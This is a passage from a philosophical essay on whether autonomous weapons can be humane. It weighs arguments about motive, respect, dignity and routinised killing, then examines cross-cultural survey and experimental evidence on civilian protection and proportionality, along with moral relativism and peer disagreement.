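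Many ordinary soldiers would also fail the requirement. Heller points out that most people in a firefight simply want to survive. A conscript who shoots at men running towards his trench may not think about whether the war is just or whether their lives have value. If a killing is acceptable only when the killer acts for moral reasons, much of the killing in just wars is wrong too. A defender of the argument could reply that the conscript can at least act for moral reasons, and that this capacity may stop him from shooting once the enemy surrenders. But if he never uses it, it makes no difference to the people he shoots.

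The commander's reasons for launching an autonomous weapon may matter more than the weapon's lack of reasons. According to Heller, autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because they only carry out targeting rules that people have given them. If so, we should ask why the commander launched the weapon. The commander may well have good reasons, such as stopping an invasion with as few civilian deaths as possible.

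Purves and his co-authors reply that the weapon is not inert, since its whole purpose is to choose targets as a soldier would. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, object on more technical grounds that engineers train modern systems instead of writing out every rule. If a network has learned to respond to an accidental feature of its training images, nobody chose the rule that the weapon follows.

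The ICRC also worries that the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, or where and when. Heller responds that this is nothing new. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it, and soldiers have long fired barrages into areas without aiming at anyone in particular.

These examples show that a commander can have good reasons for attacking a whole class of targets. But his reasons apply to a particular killing only if the situation is still roughly what he had in mind. If he releases a weapon for ten minutes against a column of tanks crossing a bridge, his reason for stopping the column applies to every tank it hits. If he lets it roam for three days, it may hit a tank he no longer has that reason to attack, because the crew has turned round and is driving home. This is a good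 argument for short missions, small areas and narrow descriptions of targets, but not for rejecting all autonomous weapons.

Purves and his co-authors don't treat acting for the right reasons as decisive either. In a passage Heller quotes, they write that if autonomous weapons would cut civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000, this "might very well override" the problem.

### Can a machine kill someone with respect?

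Christof Heyns, the former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine determine whether to use force against a person may amount to treating that person as an object. In a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, he wrote that the target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by comparing killing in war with a trial. A defendant has the right to question whether a rule fits his case and to have other people consider what he says. Asaro thinks a program that gave more accurate verdicts than judges would still be unacceptable, because human judgement is part of what justice is. He concludes that a person must make an informed and considered decision for each use of lethal force.

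The comparison with a trial doesn't work well for enemy soldiers, since they get no hearing from human attackers either. A sniper may lawfully kill a man because of his uniform without considering anything else about him. The comparison works better for someone in civilian clothes who is behaving suspiciously, because his life depends on how somebody interprets what he is doing. Asaro's standard also requires more than having a human press the button. He says a poorly trained person who has to approve targets from a list, without time to think, "may be no better than an automaton". Much of the targeting done by humans would not meet that standard.

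If a machine became better than people at telling civilians from combatants, Asaro would use it to advise a person who makes the decision. That person could still prevent wrongful attacks, even with worse judgment than the machine. Suppose a weapon proposes 100 attacks, three of them wrongful, and a human reviewer can veto attacks but not order new ones. If he stops one of the three, two wrongful attacks remain, and if he stops none, there are still only three. His mistaken vetoes let lawful targets escape, which may lead to deaths later, but they don't add wrongful attacks.

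Where there is a reliable radio link and enough time, a human reviewer can veto the weapon's proposed attacks, so greater accuracy is not by itself a reason to remove the reviewer. The humanitarian case for full autonomy has to rest on situations where a veto is impractical, such as a missile attack on a ship or a battlefield where jamming cuts the link. The danger of a veto is that commanders may rely on the reviewer to catch errors and let the weapon propose more doubtful attacks, while the reviewer approves almost everything.

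Sparrow gives the most careful version of the argument from respect. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". On this view, soldiers should relate to an enemy as a person even when they kill him, partly by recognising what makes him a combatant and accepting that he would otherwise have a right not to be attacked. If a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have decided that this particular man should die, so that relationship is missing.

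Sparrow himself raises the main difficulty, which is that the killer may be the officer who launches the robot, and the robot only his tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom he will kill, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If these weapons allow the required relationship between killer and killed, it is hard to see why a robot would not.

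Heller points out that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people below, and that artillery crews fire at positions located by radar. In most American drone killings, according to Heller, the operators attacked men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose identities they didn't know. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program aimed the weapon, and some might prefer the program. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that pleading with a human killer who can show pity but refuses could be an extra torment.

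This reply shows that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons as disrespectful should also worry about artillery, but not that artillery is respectful. Sparrow notes that many people are also uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison might lower their opinion of older weapons rather than persuade them to think better of autonomous ones.

The comparison also leaves out the fact that a shell doesn't sort people. Renic and Schwarz argue that the offence to dignity lies in how a program selects someone, not in the explosion that kills him. The program reduces him to measurements and marks him for attack because they resemble a pattern, and he has no way to know this or contest it. But classification alone can't be what makes this wrong, because a soldier who looks for enemy uniforms also classifies people. The objection is strongest against a weapon that infers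 from a man's movements that he is a fighter, and very weak against one that looks for tanks.

Heller says no one can rebut a person who thinks avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths, but we can still examine what that position implies. Sparrow makes a good case that harm is not all that matters. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him, even if convention partly determines what counts as mutilation. It is harder to say how many lives this kind of respect is worth.

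Sparrow argues that comparing the weapons with soldiers sets the standard too low. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, the fact that other soldiers kill three does not excuse him. That is true, but a commander choosing between two forces is in a different position. Both forces try to spare civilians, and both sometimes fail. If he sends the one that shows more respect, although it will probably kill three civilians instead of two, he accepts another civilian death for the sake of that respect. Sparrow himself accepts that fewer noncombatant deaths would make a strong consequentialist case for the weapons, that is, one based on results.

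The people at risk may have their own view. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. He calls such consent coerced, because the civilians are choosing between two threats they never agreed to face. He is right that their preference doesn't justify attacking them. But if an attack will happen anyway, it seems odd to defend their dignity by exposing them to the danger they fear more. Those drones had human pilots, so we can't tell from this example how people would feel about autonomous ones.

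### When killing becomes routine

Arkin and Heller both emphasise atrocities that soldiers commit in fear or rage. Renic and Schwarz point out that some of the worst atrocities in history were cold and well organised. Their examples include British operations against civilians in the Boer War, the Nazi camps and the American use of "body counts" in Vietnam. They argue that systems which classify people and process them efficiently tend to weaken restraint, and that autonomous weapons are such systems, though they say explicitly that these weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide.

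They base their explanation on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described in 1973 how people come to take part in mass violence:

- Authorisation: someone in authority approves the violence, so those who carry it out stop treating it as their own decision. With an autonomous weapon, Renic and Schwarz expect commanders to defer to a computer that seems more objective than they are.
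- Routinisation: the work becomes a series of small technical tasks, which leaves few occasions to ask whether it should be done. Programmers, analysts and operators each handle only a part of an attack.
- Dehumanisation: people stop seeing the victims as human, and may lose some of their own sense of responsibility too. A commander who sees only categories and probabilities has less to remind him that the targets are people.

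In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave units a reason to kill anyone who might be an enemy. More recently, officials at first justified the drone programme as a response to confirmed, high-level terrorists, but the standards fell as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

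In all of these cases, people did the killing or operated the weapons. The cases show that organisations can lose their restraint, but not that autonomy makes the loss worse, and Renic and Schwarz do not measure how much autonomy would add. The cases also count against simply requiring a human operator, because having one did not prevent the abuses.

Even so, the argument exposes a gap in the case for the weapons. A machine that never gets angry will not take revenge on a village, but it will work through a list of targets that is far too broad without anyone near the attack becoming uncomfortable. Renic and Schwarz mention that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts describe the strikes as intimate and distressing for operators. If that is generally true, replacing the operators would remove some of the people most likely to object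 and leave the policymakers who had grown used to the strikes.

Heller prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would check that the target is lawful and the weapon reliable before a mission, when they are calm and have time. This should reduce mistakes caused by panic, but it might do little to prevent those caused by routine, because officers could end up signing the certificates automatically. A government could watch for this by checking whether its definitions of a legitimate target become broader after it adopts the weapons, and whether officers ever refuse certification.

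### "Only androids can be ethical"

Joseph Nadeau turned the whole objection round in a 2006 paper called *Only Androids Can Be Ethical*. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, set out his argument in steps and use it to support replacing human soldiers, provided that the weapons can tell combatants from civilians. In slightly simpler words, it goes like this:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it acts with free will.
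2. An action is free only if there were reasons behind it beforehand.
3. Except in rare cases, humans don't act on such reasons.
4. A robot does act on them if its software is a neural network or a theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions by logic.
5. So only androids, and not humans, can act ethically.

The support for the third premise comes from psychology. People are often poor at logic, and some psychologists think we invent many of our reasons after we have acted.

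The trouble is that "reason" can mean two things. One is a cause. The reason a landmine explodes is that somebody stepped on it, though nobody would say that the mine acts freely. In this sense a neural network has reasons for what it does, but so do humans, so on this reading the third premise is false.

A reason can also be something that the agent treats as counting in favour of an action. The second premise is plausible only in this sense, but the fourth premise then fails. When a network labels a shape as a tank and the weapon fires, the label causes the shot, but that doesn't show that the network treats anything as counting in favour of firing. The third premise is also doubtful in this sense. A driver who brakes because a child ran into the road acts for a reason, even if he has no time to reason about it and would do badly in a logic test.

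The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the premises were true. The second premise makes reasons necessary for freedom, but not sufficient, so a robot could have reasons and still not be free. The third premise also allows that humans sometimes act on reasons, which means they can sometimes act ethically.

Umbrello and colleagues don't need such a strong conclusion. They define an ethical weapon as one that follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which requires no free will. But by that definition, a soldier who follows the same rules is ethical too, however confused his reasoning. That leaves Arkin's more modest claim that machines might follow the rules more often than soldiers do.

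### Which sense of "humane" does each argument concern?

The toy-gun case concerns humane conduct, because a weapon might attack people whom the law protects. The argument from mercy is mainly about outcome. Its defenders want to save people whom a soldier may lawfully kill, as well as civilians whom soldiers have been ordered to kill unlawfully. Renic and Schwarz's argument is about both conduct and outcome over many years, as an organisation gets used to killing.

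The demand that a weapon act for the right reasons is about motive, and the critics are correct that no current weapon can meet it. Respect is closer to motive than to the other two senses, but it also depends on how the attacker treats the target, whatever he feels. Nadeau's argument starts as a claim about motive, since it concerns free will and responsibility. Umbrello and colleagues define "ethical" in terms of conduct.

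Some critics argue that because a machine has no concern for anyone, it cannot be humane and nobody should let it make decisions about killing. If "humane" refers to motive, the claim that machines lack concern is very plausible, but the conclusion follows only if a good motive at the moment of killing matters more than the lives a better weapon might save. Few of the critics discussed here defend that premise without qualification. If "humane" refers to conduct or outcome, a machine's lack of concern does not show that its decisions are inhumane. That depends on how often the weapon kills the wrong people and what its owners use it for.

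## How much do cultures disagree about humane conduct in war?

The objection that nobody can determine what is humane depends on how deeply cultures disagree and what they disagree about. Suppose two officers from different countries argue over an air strike on a rocket crew in a village. They may disagree about facts, such as whether the villagers had already fled. They may both want to protect civilians but disagree about how much weight to give civilian lives. One may think stopping the rockets was worth five civilian lives, while the other thinks it was worth one at most. Or they may disagree about principle, because one believes villagers who support the enemy deserve no protection.

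Better reconnaissance could settle the argument about facts. Officers who disagree only about how much weight to give each consideration still share many judgements, such as condemning a strike that killed 500 people to destroy one rocket. Disagreement about principle fits the objection best, but the evidence suggests it is the least common of the three kinds, at least on the basic rules.

### What states have signed and what older traditions forbid

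Every country has adopted the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (ICRC, *People on War*, 2016), so all governments have formally accepted the same rules on the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. They agree less fully on the rules about attacks in Additional Protocol I. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, India and Israel have not. The United States does accept distinction and proportionality as customary law.

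Signatures are also weak evidence about cultures. A government may sign for its reputation, and Western diplomats greatly influenced the 1949 texts while much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. Rules made long before the Conventions are better evidence that different cultures reached similar conclusions.

Many cultures have had rules to limit harm in war. Somali custom lists people who are "spared from the spear", including women, children, the elderly, religious men and peace envoys. From the late tenth century, church councils in France threatened to excommunicate anyone who robbed peasants or struck unarmed clergy. A Buddhist text on kingship, the *Satyaka* sutra, advises that a ruler who has to fight should try to capture his enemies alive.

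Some of these traditions protected their own members better than outsiders. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians. In the *Mahavamsa*, a Buddhist chronicle from Sri Lanka, monks console a king who regrets killing a vast number of enemies. They tell him he has killed only one and a half people, because only one of the dead had fully embraced Buddhism and another had partly embraced it. The monks disagree on principle with anyone who thinks that all the dead counted.

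### Islamic and Hindu rules compared

Islamic and Hindu writers developed two of the most detailed early sets of rules for war. According to Malik's *Muwatta*, an eighth-century collection of traditions, the first caliph, Abu Bakr, told an army leaving for Syria not to kill women, children or the old and infirm, and to leave monks alone. He also forbade his men to cut down fruit trees, or to slaughter livestock except for food. The *Laws of Manu*, a Sanskrit code that the scholar Patrick Olivelle dates to around the second century CE, forbids a warrior to strike an enemy who is asleep, naked, disarmed, badly wounded or running away, or who folds his hands and says "I am yours". It also protects a man who is only watching the battle.

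Both sets of rules limit whom a fighter may kill, but Abu Bakr's mostly protect people who don't fight, while Manu's mostly protect warriors who can't defend themselves. Manu's rules for warriors are stricter than modern law, which lets soldiers shoot an enemy who is asleep or retreating. His rule against killing naked men would also have forbidden shooting the German whom Robert Graves saw in his bath.

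Manu tells a king conducting a siege to spoil the enemy's food, water, fodder and fuel, which hurts everyone inside the walls. Muslim jurists disagreed about similar tactics. Al-Awza'i held to Abu Bakr's ban on cutting down trees, but Abu Hanifa did not. In Majid Khadduri's translation, al-Shaybani, an eighth-century jurist of Abu Hanifa's school, allows an army to flood a city or bombard it with catapults even though women and children are inside. If the defenders use Muslim children as shields, the attackers may still shoot but must aim at the defenders. Modern lawyers will recognise this as incidental harm, but al-Shaybani sets no limit on how much of it is acceptable.

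Both traditions also allowed things that the Geneva Conventions forbid. Manu lists war captives among the kinds of slaves. Many classical Muslim jurists let the ruler choose whether to execute, enslave, ransom or free a captured fighter. Ahmed Al-Dawoody explains in *The Islamic Law of War* (2011) that others thought execution unlawful, citing a verse of the Quran that mentions only release and ransom.

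Neither tradition has a single view of what is permissible. Hindu writers distinguished righteous war from deceitful war, and the *Arthashastra*, a manual of statecraft, recommends poison and assassination. But it also tells troops who storm a fort to spare anyone who surrenders, throws away his weapons or does not fight. We can't infer from these texts that armies followed their rules. In the *Mahabharata*, both sides agree on rules before the great battle and then break them.

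### What people in 16 countries told the ICRC

The ICRC's pollsters surveyed 17,762 people between June and September 2016. Ten of the 16 samples came from places affected by armed conflict, and the other six from Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The table shows the answers from eleven of the samples, using the ICRC's place names.

| Sample | Fighters should avoid civilians as much as possible | Wrong to attack fighters in a village, knowing many civilians would die | Wrong to attack hospitals and medics | A captive can be tortured for important military information |
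|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99% | 81% | 98% | 39% |
| China | 88% | 75% | 76% | 15% |
| Colombia | 95% | 77% | 87% | 15% |
| France | 89% | 54% | 91% | 26% |
| Israel | 88% | 23% | 66% | 50% |
| Nigeria | 91% | 81% | 91% | 70% |
| Palestine | 73% | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| South Sudan | 49% | 52% | 60% | 18% |
| Ukraine | 71% | 79% | 90% | 21% |
| United Kingdom | 87% | 46% | 88% | 26% |
| United States | 78% | 36% | 76% | 46% |
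| All 16 | 83% | 59% | 82% | 36% |

People agree most about the general rules. In every sample, far more people wanted fighters to avoid civilians than wanted them to attack civilians too, although 31% in South Sudan wanted such attacks. Majorities everywhere thought it wrong to attack hospitals, and at least 57% in every sample thought it wrong to deprive civilians of food, medicine or water.

The agreement weakens when protecting civilians means giving up a military advantage. Most Americans and Israelis wanted fighters to avoid civilians as much as possible, but only 36% of Americans and 23% of Israelis thought it wrong to attack enemy fighters in a village knowing that many civilians would die. These answers are consistent with each other and don't necessarily conflict with the law, which permits some attacks that kill civilians. People who called such attacks "part of war" rather than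 "wrong" may be resigned to them without approving of them.

The answers on villages cut across familiar cultural lines. Afghans, Colombians, Iraqis, Nigerians and Ukrainians have little in common in religion or history, yet between 77% and 81% of each group called the attack wrong. In four Western countries the figure ranged from 36% in the United States to 68% in Switzerland. Experience of war may explain part of this, since 78% of people in the conflict-affected places thought the attack wrong, compared with 50% in the other group. But Israel, which is in the conflict-affected group, had the lowest figure of all. People's answers may depend more on whether they imagine themselves in the village or in the aircraft.

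Answers about torture can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Nigeria, 61% said that torture was wrong, but 70% said that a captive could be tortured for important information, so at least 31% said both. Some of the disagreement was also about facts. When interviewers told people who would allow such torture that their country had agreed to ban it, 37% changed their minds.

Respondents disagreed about principle on one question, whether fighters may ignore the laws of war if the enemy ignores them. The Geneva Conventions forbid this, at least in the treatment of civilians and prisoners. Overall, 36% of respondents thought fighters may do so, compared with 59% in China and 13% in Switzerland.

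### Differences within countries and between them

The ICRC's figures suggest that roughly 84% of the variation in answers to the village question is between people in the same country. For this estimate, we count each answer as either "wrong" or anything else, and give all 16 samples equal weight. An average of about 65% of people said "wrong", so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.228. The variance between the 16 national percentages is about 0.035, or roughly 16% of the total.

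By the same calculation, differences between countries account for about 14% of the variation in answers about torturing a captive and 10% for attacking hospitals. These shares are small partly because people in the same country often disagree on yes-or-no questions. Even if 80% of people in one country said "wrong" and only 20% in another did, the share between countries would be 36%.

The figures are approximate because the pollsters used different methods in different places. They interviewed Afghans face to face and Americans online. In South Sudan they spoke only to people in the capital, and they found Syrians in Lebanon through personal contacts. In Yemen, where they telephoned, 100% of people gave the same answer to several questions, which hardly ever happens in an honest poll. Without Yemen, the share of disagreement on the village question that lies between countries falls to about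 12%. Most of the disagreement the ICRC found would therefore remain even if every country fought only under its own people's standards.

Politics seems to explain some of the variation within countries. In a survey of Americans described by Good Authority, a political science site, 26% of hardcore Trump supporters agreed that the United States should avoid air strikes that would kill innocent civilians, against 75% of the other respondents. This 49-point gap is slightly wider than the gap between the United States and Afghanistan on the ICRC's village question, although the wording was different and the researchers had singled out an unusually committed group. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes six studies of Israelis and Americans, which found that ideology was related to how many civilian deaths people would accept. Most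 of the studies involved a strike on a military headquarters in a populated area.

### Our soldiers or their civilians?

People find it hardest to stay committed to protecting civilians when doing so would mean the deaths of their own soldiers. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* describes a 2015 experiment in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran and choose between continuing a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56% preferred to drop the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still did when it would kill two million.

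A bomb aimed at a city to break the enemy's will violates distinction, so many of these people were willing to set aside a principle that most Americans endorse in general. This doesn't show that they were indifferent to it. In *Attitudes Toward the Use of Force*, 3,000 Americans compared possible attacks that differed in several ways and preferred those on military targets and combatants to those on civilians.

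In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested whether Sagan and Valentino's result was peculiar to Americans by running an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the British were the least willing, and the French and Americans were about equal. In the ICRC's survey, however, the French were much more likely than the Americans to condemn the attack on a village, so even the ranking of countries depends on the question.

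The four publics did reason in much the same way. In each country, a majority or close to one would support using nuclear weapons if they were more effective than conventional ones, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Dill and colleagues found that absolute prohibitions had little influence. People who cared more about their compatriots than about foreign civilians, or who were keener on retribution, gave different answers from others in their country.

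This disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give foreign lives, but it is also partly about principle. A person who values one compatriot's life as much as two foreign lives may still agree with a more impartial neighbour about many attacks, but someone who gives foreign civilians no weight will not. The four countries are fairly rich democracies, so we can't infer from their similarity whether people in China or Nigeria would respond the same way.

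### Opinions about autonomous weapons

In a late 2020 Ipsos poll of about 19,000 adults in 28 countries, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. Ipsos conducted the poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups that want a ban. Opposition reached 76% in Sweden, while 56% of respondents in India were in favour. Slim majorities were opposed in both the United States and China, whose results were closer to each other than to India's. The poll is almost six years old and predates the recent use of autonomous drones in Ukraine. It was also conducted online, so the Indian sample was richer and more urban than the country as a whole.

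About two-thirds of the opponents chose as their reason that machines should not be allowed to kill. Experiments suggest that many people would be more flexible than this principle, which it seems no improvement in accuracy could satisfy. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops better than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons would make more mistakes than human-operated systems. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity led people to oppose the weapons.

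Much of this opposition may therefore rest on a factual belief that autonomous weapons kill the wrong people more often than soldiers do. Nobody can yet confirm or refute this belief. Both experiments involved only Americans, so it is unclear whether evidence that the weapons are more accurate would persuade people in Sweden.

### What people want driverless cars to do

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), the largest study of moral choices across countries, is about driverless cars rather than war. It describes an online game in which a car's brakes fail and the player decides who will die. The car might hit two elderly women, for example, or swerve and kill its passenger and a dog. Players in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices.

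Worldwide, players most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by how similar their players' choices were. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group that included Japan, China and Saudi Arabia than in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Players in more individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives. In countries with weaker legal institutions, players were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

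The biggest differences were mostly in how strongly people held the same preferences. In a later study, Awad and colleagues asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about the trolley problem, in which one person's death can save five. In every country, more people approved of diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person than of pushing a man in front of it. The share of people who approved of each action varied between countries.

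Deriving a weapon's rules from these results would be a mistake. Nobody in the road is an enemy, so players never have to decide who is a legitimate target, which is the first question in any attack. Players also know exactly who will die, whereas an attacker may not know whether the people in a house are fighters or a family. They have no option to spare everyone, although a weapon can usually hold its fire. The game also omits the choice between a compatriot and a foreign civilian, which mattered so much in the experiment by Dill and colleagues.

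The game may even exaggerate how much people want to discriminate. Players had to choose between a man and a woman, for example, and could not say that it made no difference. In a 2020 study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both the same, and most people chose it for characteristics such as sex and social status. The original players were also volunteers, and many were young men with internet access, who may not have been typical of their countries.

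### When experts judge the same attack

If cultural differences were the main obstacle, people with the same training in the same country should mostly agree. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested this in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, with 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) published the same experiment in English as *Unreliable Protection*.

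Every participant read about two attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a fairly small air base. The descriptions made clear that no less harmful method would achieve the same military advantage. Participants first decided whether each place was a legitimate target. If they thought it was, they could say that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, almost regardless of how many died, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they chose.

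The experts agreed about the target. The headquarters was legitimate in the view of 91% of the academics and 97% of the officers, against 74% of the public. Most experts also avoided the two extreme answers, as the rule of proportionality requires, while the public divided fairly evenly among the three. But those who named a number disagreed enormously about it:

| Group | Headquarters: median limit on civilian deaths | Range of the middle half | Air base: median limit | Range of the middle half |
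|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

A quarter of these academics would have allowed at least 500 civilian deaths to destroy the headquarters, and another quarter would have allowed no more than 50. Answers did not differ significantly between academics from different fields, or between officers with and without combat experience. Irrelevant details did influence the academics. Those who first considered an attack that would kill 30 civilians gave different limits from those who had not seen that number, and the order of the two attacks also affected their answers. The researchers found no such effects among the officers.

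American academics and officers tended to accept more civilian deaths than their counterparts from other countries, and they also disagreed more among themselves. For the headquarters, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of answers) was 5.43 times the median among American officers and 1.15 times the median among academics from other countries. Statman and colleagues had set 1 as the highest ratio they would call reasonable agreement, and every national group of academics and officers exceeded it for both targets. Removing cultural differences would therefore still leave a great deal of disagreement.

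A country's officers may also think differently from its public. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, but the Israeli public was more permissive than the American public in both the ICRC's survey and the four-country experiment. The three studies asked different questions, which may explain part of this contrast, but the contrast is still a reason to be cautious about assigning one moral outlook to a whole country.

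The experiment may also overstate how much the experts disagreed about values. In a response published with the Hebrew report, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes part of the spread to the vagueness of the rule and part to conflicting moral intuitions, but adds that participants may have estimated the military advantage differently. One officer might expect that destroying the headquarters would end the war within a week, while another might expect a deputy to take over by the evening. They could then give very different limits even if they agreed on how many civilian lives a shorter war is worth.

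## Does moral disagreement make humaneness impossible to determine?

The experts who set such different limits on civilian deaths can't all have named the right number, if there is one. But people often disagree about questions that have answers. Doctors argued for decades about what causes stomach ulcers, and most of them were wrong. So disagreement alone doesn't show that nobody can determine what is humane.

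Tersman (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that one person thinks a thing good and another thinks it bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. A modern critic of autonomous weapons can argue from moral disagreement in three ways. A relativist says there is no fact about what is humane beyond each culture's standard. Someone who believes there is such a fact can still say that disagreement should remove our confidence about what it is. A practical critic can ignore both questions and point out that whoever writes a weapon's code will impose one culture's values on everyone the weapon encounters.

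### If each culture has its own truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that their disagreements matter much more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association took the metaethical view, declaring that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's.

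Most relativists argue from the empirical claim that cultures disagree deeply about morality to the metaethical claim that moral judgments are true only relative to a group's standards. They add that reason can't always settle the deepest disagreements. Some say these disagreements are faultless, meaning that neither side has made a mistake. The empirical claim is weak for the basic rules of war, since large majorities in most countries want fighters to spare civilians and medics. It is stronger for the question of how many civilian deaths a military advantage can justify.

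Suppose, though, that metaethical relativism is true. Whether a weapon is humane would then depend on whose moral standard is used, just as the correct side of the road depends on the country. Testers could still find out whether a weapon meets the standard that most Colombians accept, and whether it does so more often than Colombian soldiers. They could do this without claiming that people who reject the standard are mistaken, which relativism would rule out.

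If humaneness depends on a culture's standards, we still have to know whose standards apply. Suppose one country's weapon destroys a rocket launcher in another country and kills three villagers, which the attackers' culture accepts and the villagers' culture does not. Agent relativists judge people by their own standards, so they would say the attack was humane and the villagers are wrong to disagree. Appraiser relativists think a moral judgment depends on the standards of the person making it, so the attackers' claim that the attack was humane and the villagers' claim that it was inhumane are both true. Appraiser relativism is the more common view, and although this result is uncomfortable, both verdicts can still be determined. Agent relativism has a worse problem, because it implies that an army that saw nothing wrong with killing prisoners could kill them humanely.

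Relativists also need each culture to have a standard, but most of the disagreement in the ICRC's survey was between people in the same country. If a culture's standard is whatever most of its members believe, a small shift in opinion could make a weapon inhumane even if the weapon did nothing differently. If each individual has their own standard instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls subjectivism, there could be as many verdicts on a weapon as there are people.

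One kind of relativism gives some support to a shared standard. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thinks that telling someone he morally ought to do something implies that he has reasons that could move him to do it. He probably has such reasons only if he has implicitly agreed with other people about how to behave, so these judgements apply only among people who share an agreement. Governments have agreed to the Geneva Conventions, so Harman's view may allow us to tell any army that it ought not to kill prisoners. However, the kind of agreement he had in mind requires an intention to comply, which a government that signs for show lacks. Two armies that spare each other's prisoners, each expecting the other to do the same, have something close to such an agreement.

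Critics sometimes add that because morality is relative, no country should impose its values on others. According to the Encyclopedia, most philosophers think this inference is mistaken. If all moral claims are relative, the duty to tolerate other cultures is relative too, and a culture that rejected it would have no reason to comply. A relativist can still object when a country exports its targeting rules, but needs a reason other than relativism.

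### Should disagreement make everyone less sure?

A critic who believes there is a fact about what is humane can still argue that nobody is entitled to much confidence about it. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, examines a recent argument of this kind:

1. The correct response to disagreement with a peer is to suspend judgement.
2. Peers disagree about a lot of morality.
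3. So we should suspend judgement about a lot of morality.

Your peer on a question is someone you think is as likely as you are to be right about it if the two of you disagree. Philosophers call the first premise conciliationism, and it is easiest to accept in simple cases. Suppose two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $43 while the other gets $49. Both should become less sure of their answers, and it would be unfair for the first to say, "The answer is $43, so you must have slipped up this time." Conciliationists rule this out with a principle called Independence, which says that when you assess how reliable the other person is, you have to leave out the belief you disagree about and the reasoning that led you to it.

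Vavova defends conciliationism against the charge that it leads to an absurd degree of moral scepticism. Suppose an officer meets a commander who sees nothing wrong with killing children. To count the commander as a peer, the officer needs good evidence that the commander's moral judgement is as reliable as his own. Under Independence, he can't use his belief that killing children is wrong, because that is what they disagree about. If they also disagree about nearly everything else in morality, he has hardly any shared ground on which to test the commander's judgement. He therefore has no good reason to consider the commander a peer, and conciliationism doesn't require him to suspend judgement. Vavova adds that people rarely disagree about the most basic moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad.

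The argument's weak point is that the officer has also lost much of his evidence that he is the more reliable of the two. Vavova claims only that conciliationism does not lead from such deep disagreements to scepticism. She accepts that they might support scepticism in some other way.

She also accepts that conciliationism may require us to suspend judgement on harder questions, such as whether torture or the death penalty is ever justified. She finds this reasonable because we may have poor evidence or strong political biases on such questions. How many civilian deaths would be excessive is probably a question of this sort. The academics who set limits for an attack on a military headquarters resemble the friends in the restaurant much more than they resemble the officer and the commander. They had similar expertise and read the same description, yet some set limits ten times as high as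 others did.

If these academics consider one another peers, they should lose confidence in their numbers. But an academic who said 50 and one who said 500 would both allow an attack that would kill ten civilians and forbid one that would kill 5,000. Their disagreement with each other therefore gives neither a reason to give up those judgements. They need to suspend judgement only about attacks that would kill between 50 and 500 civilians.

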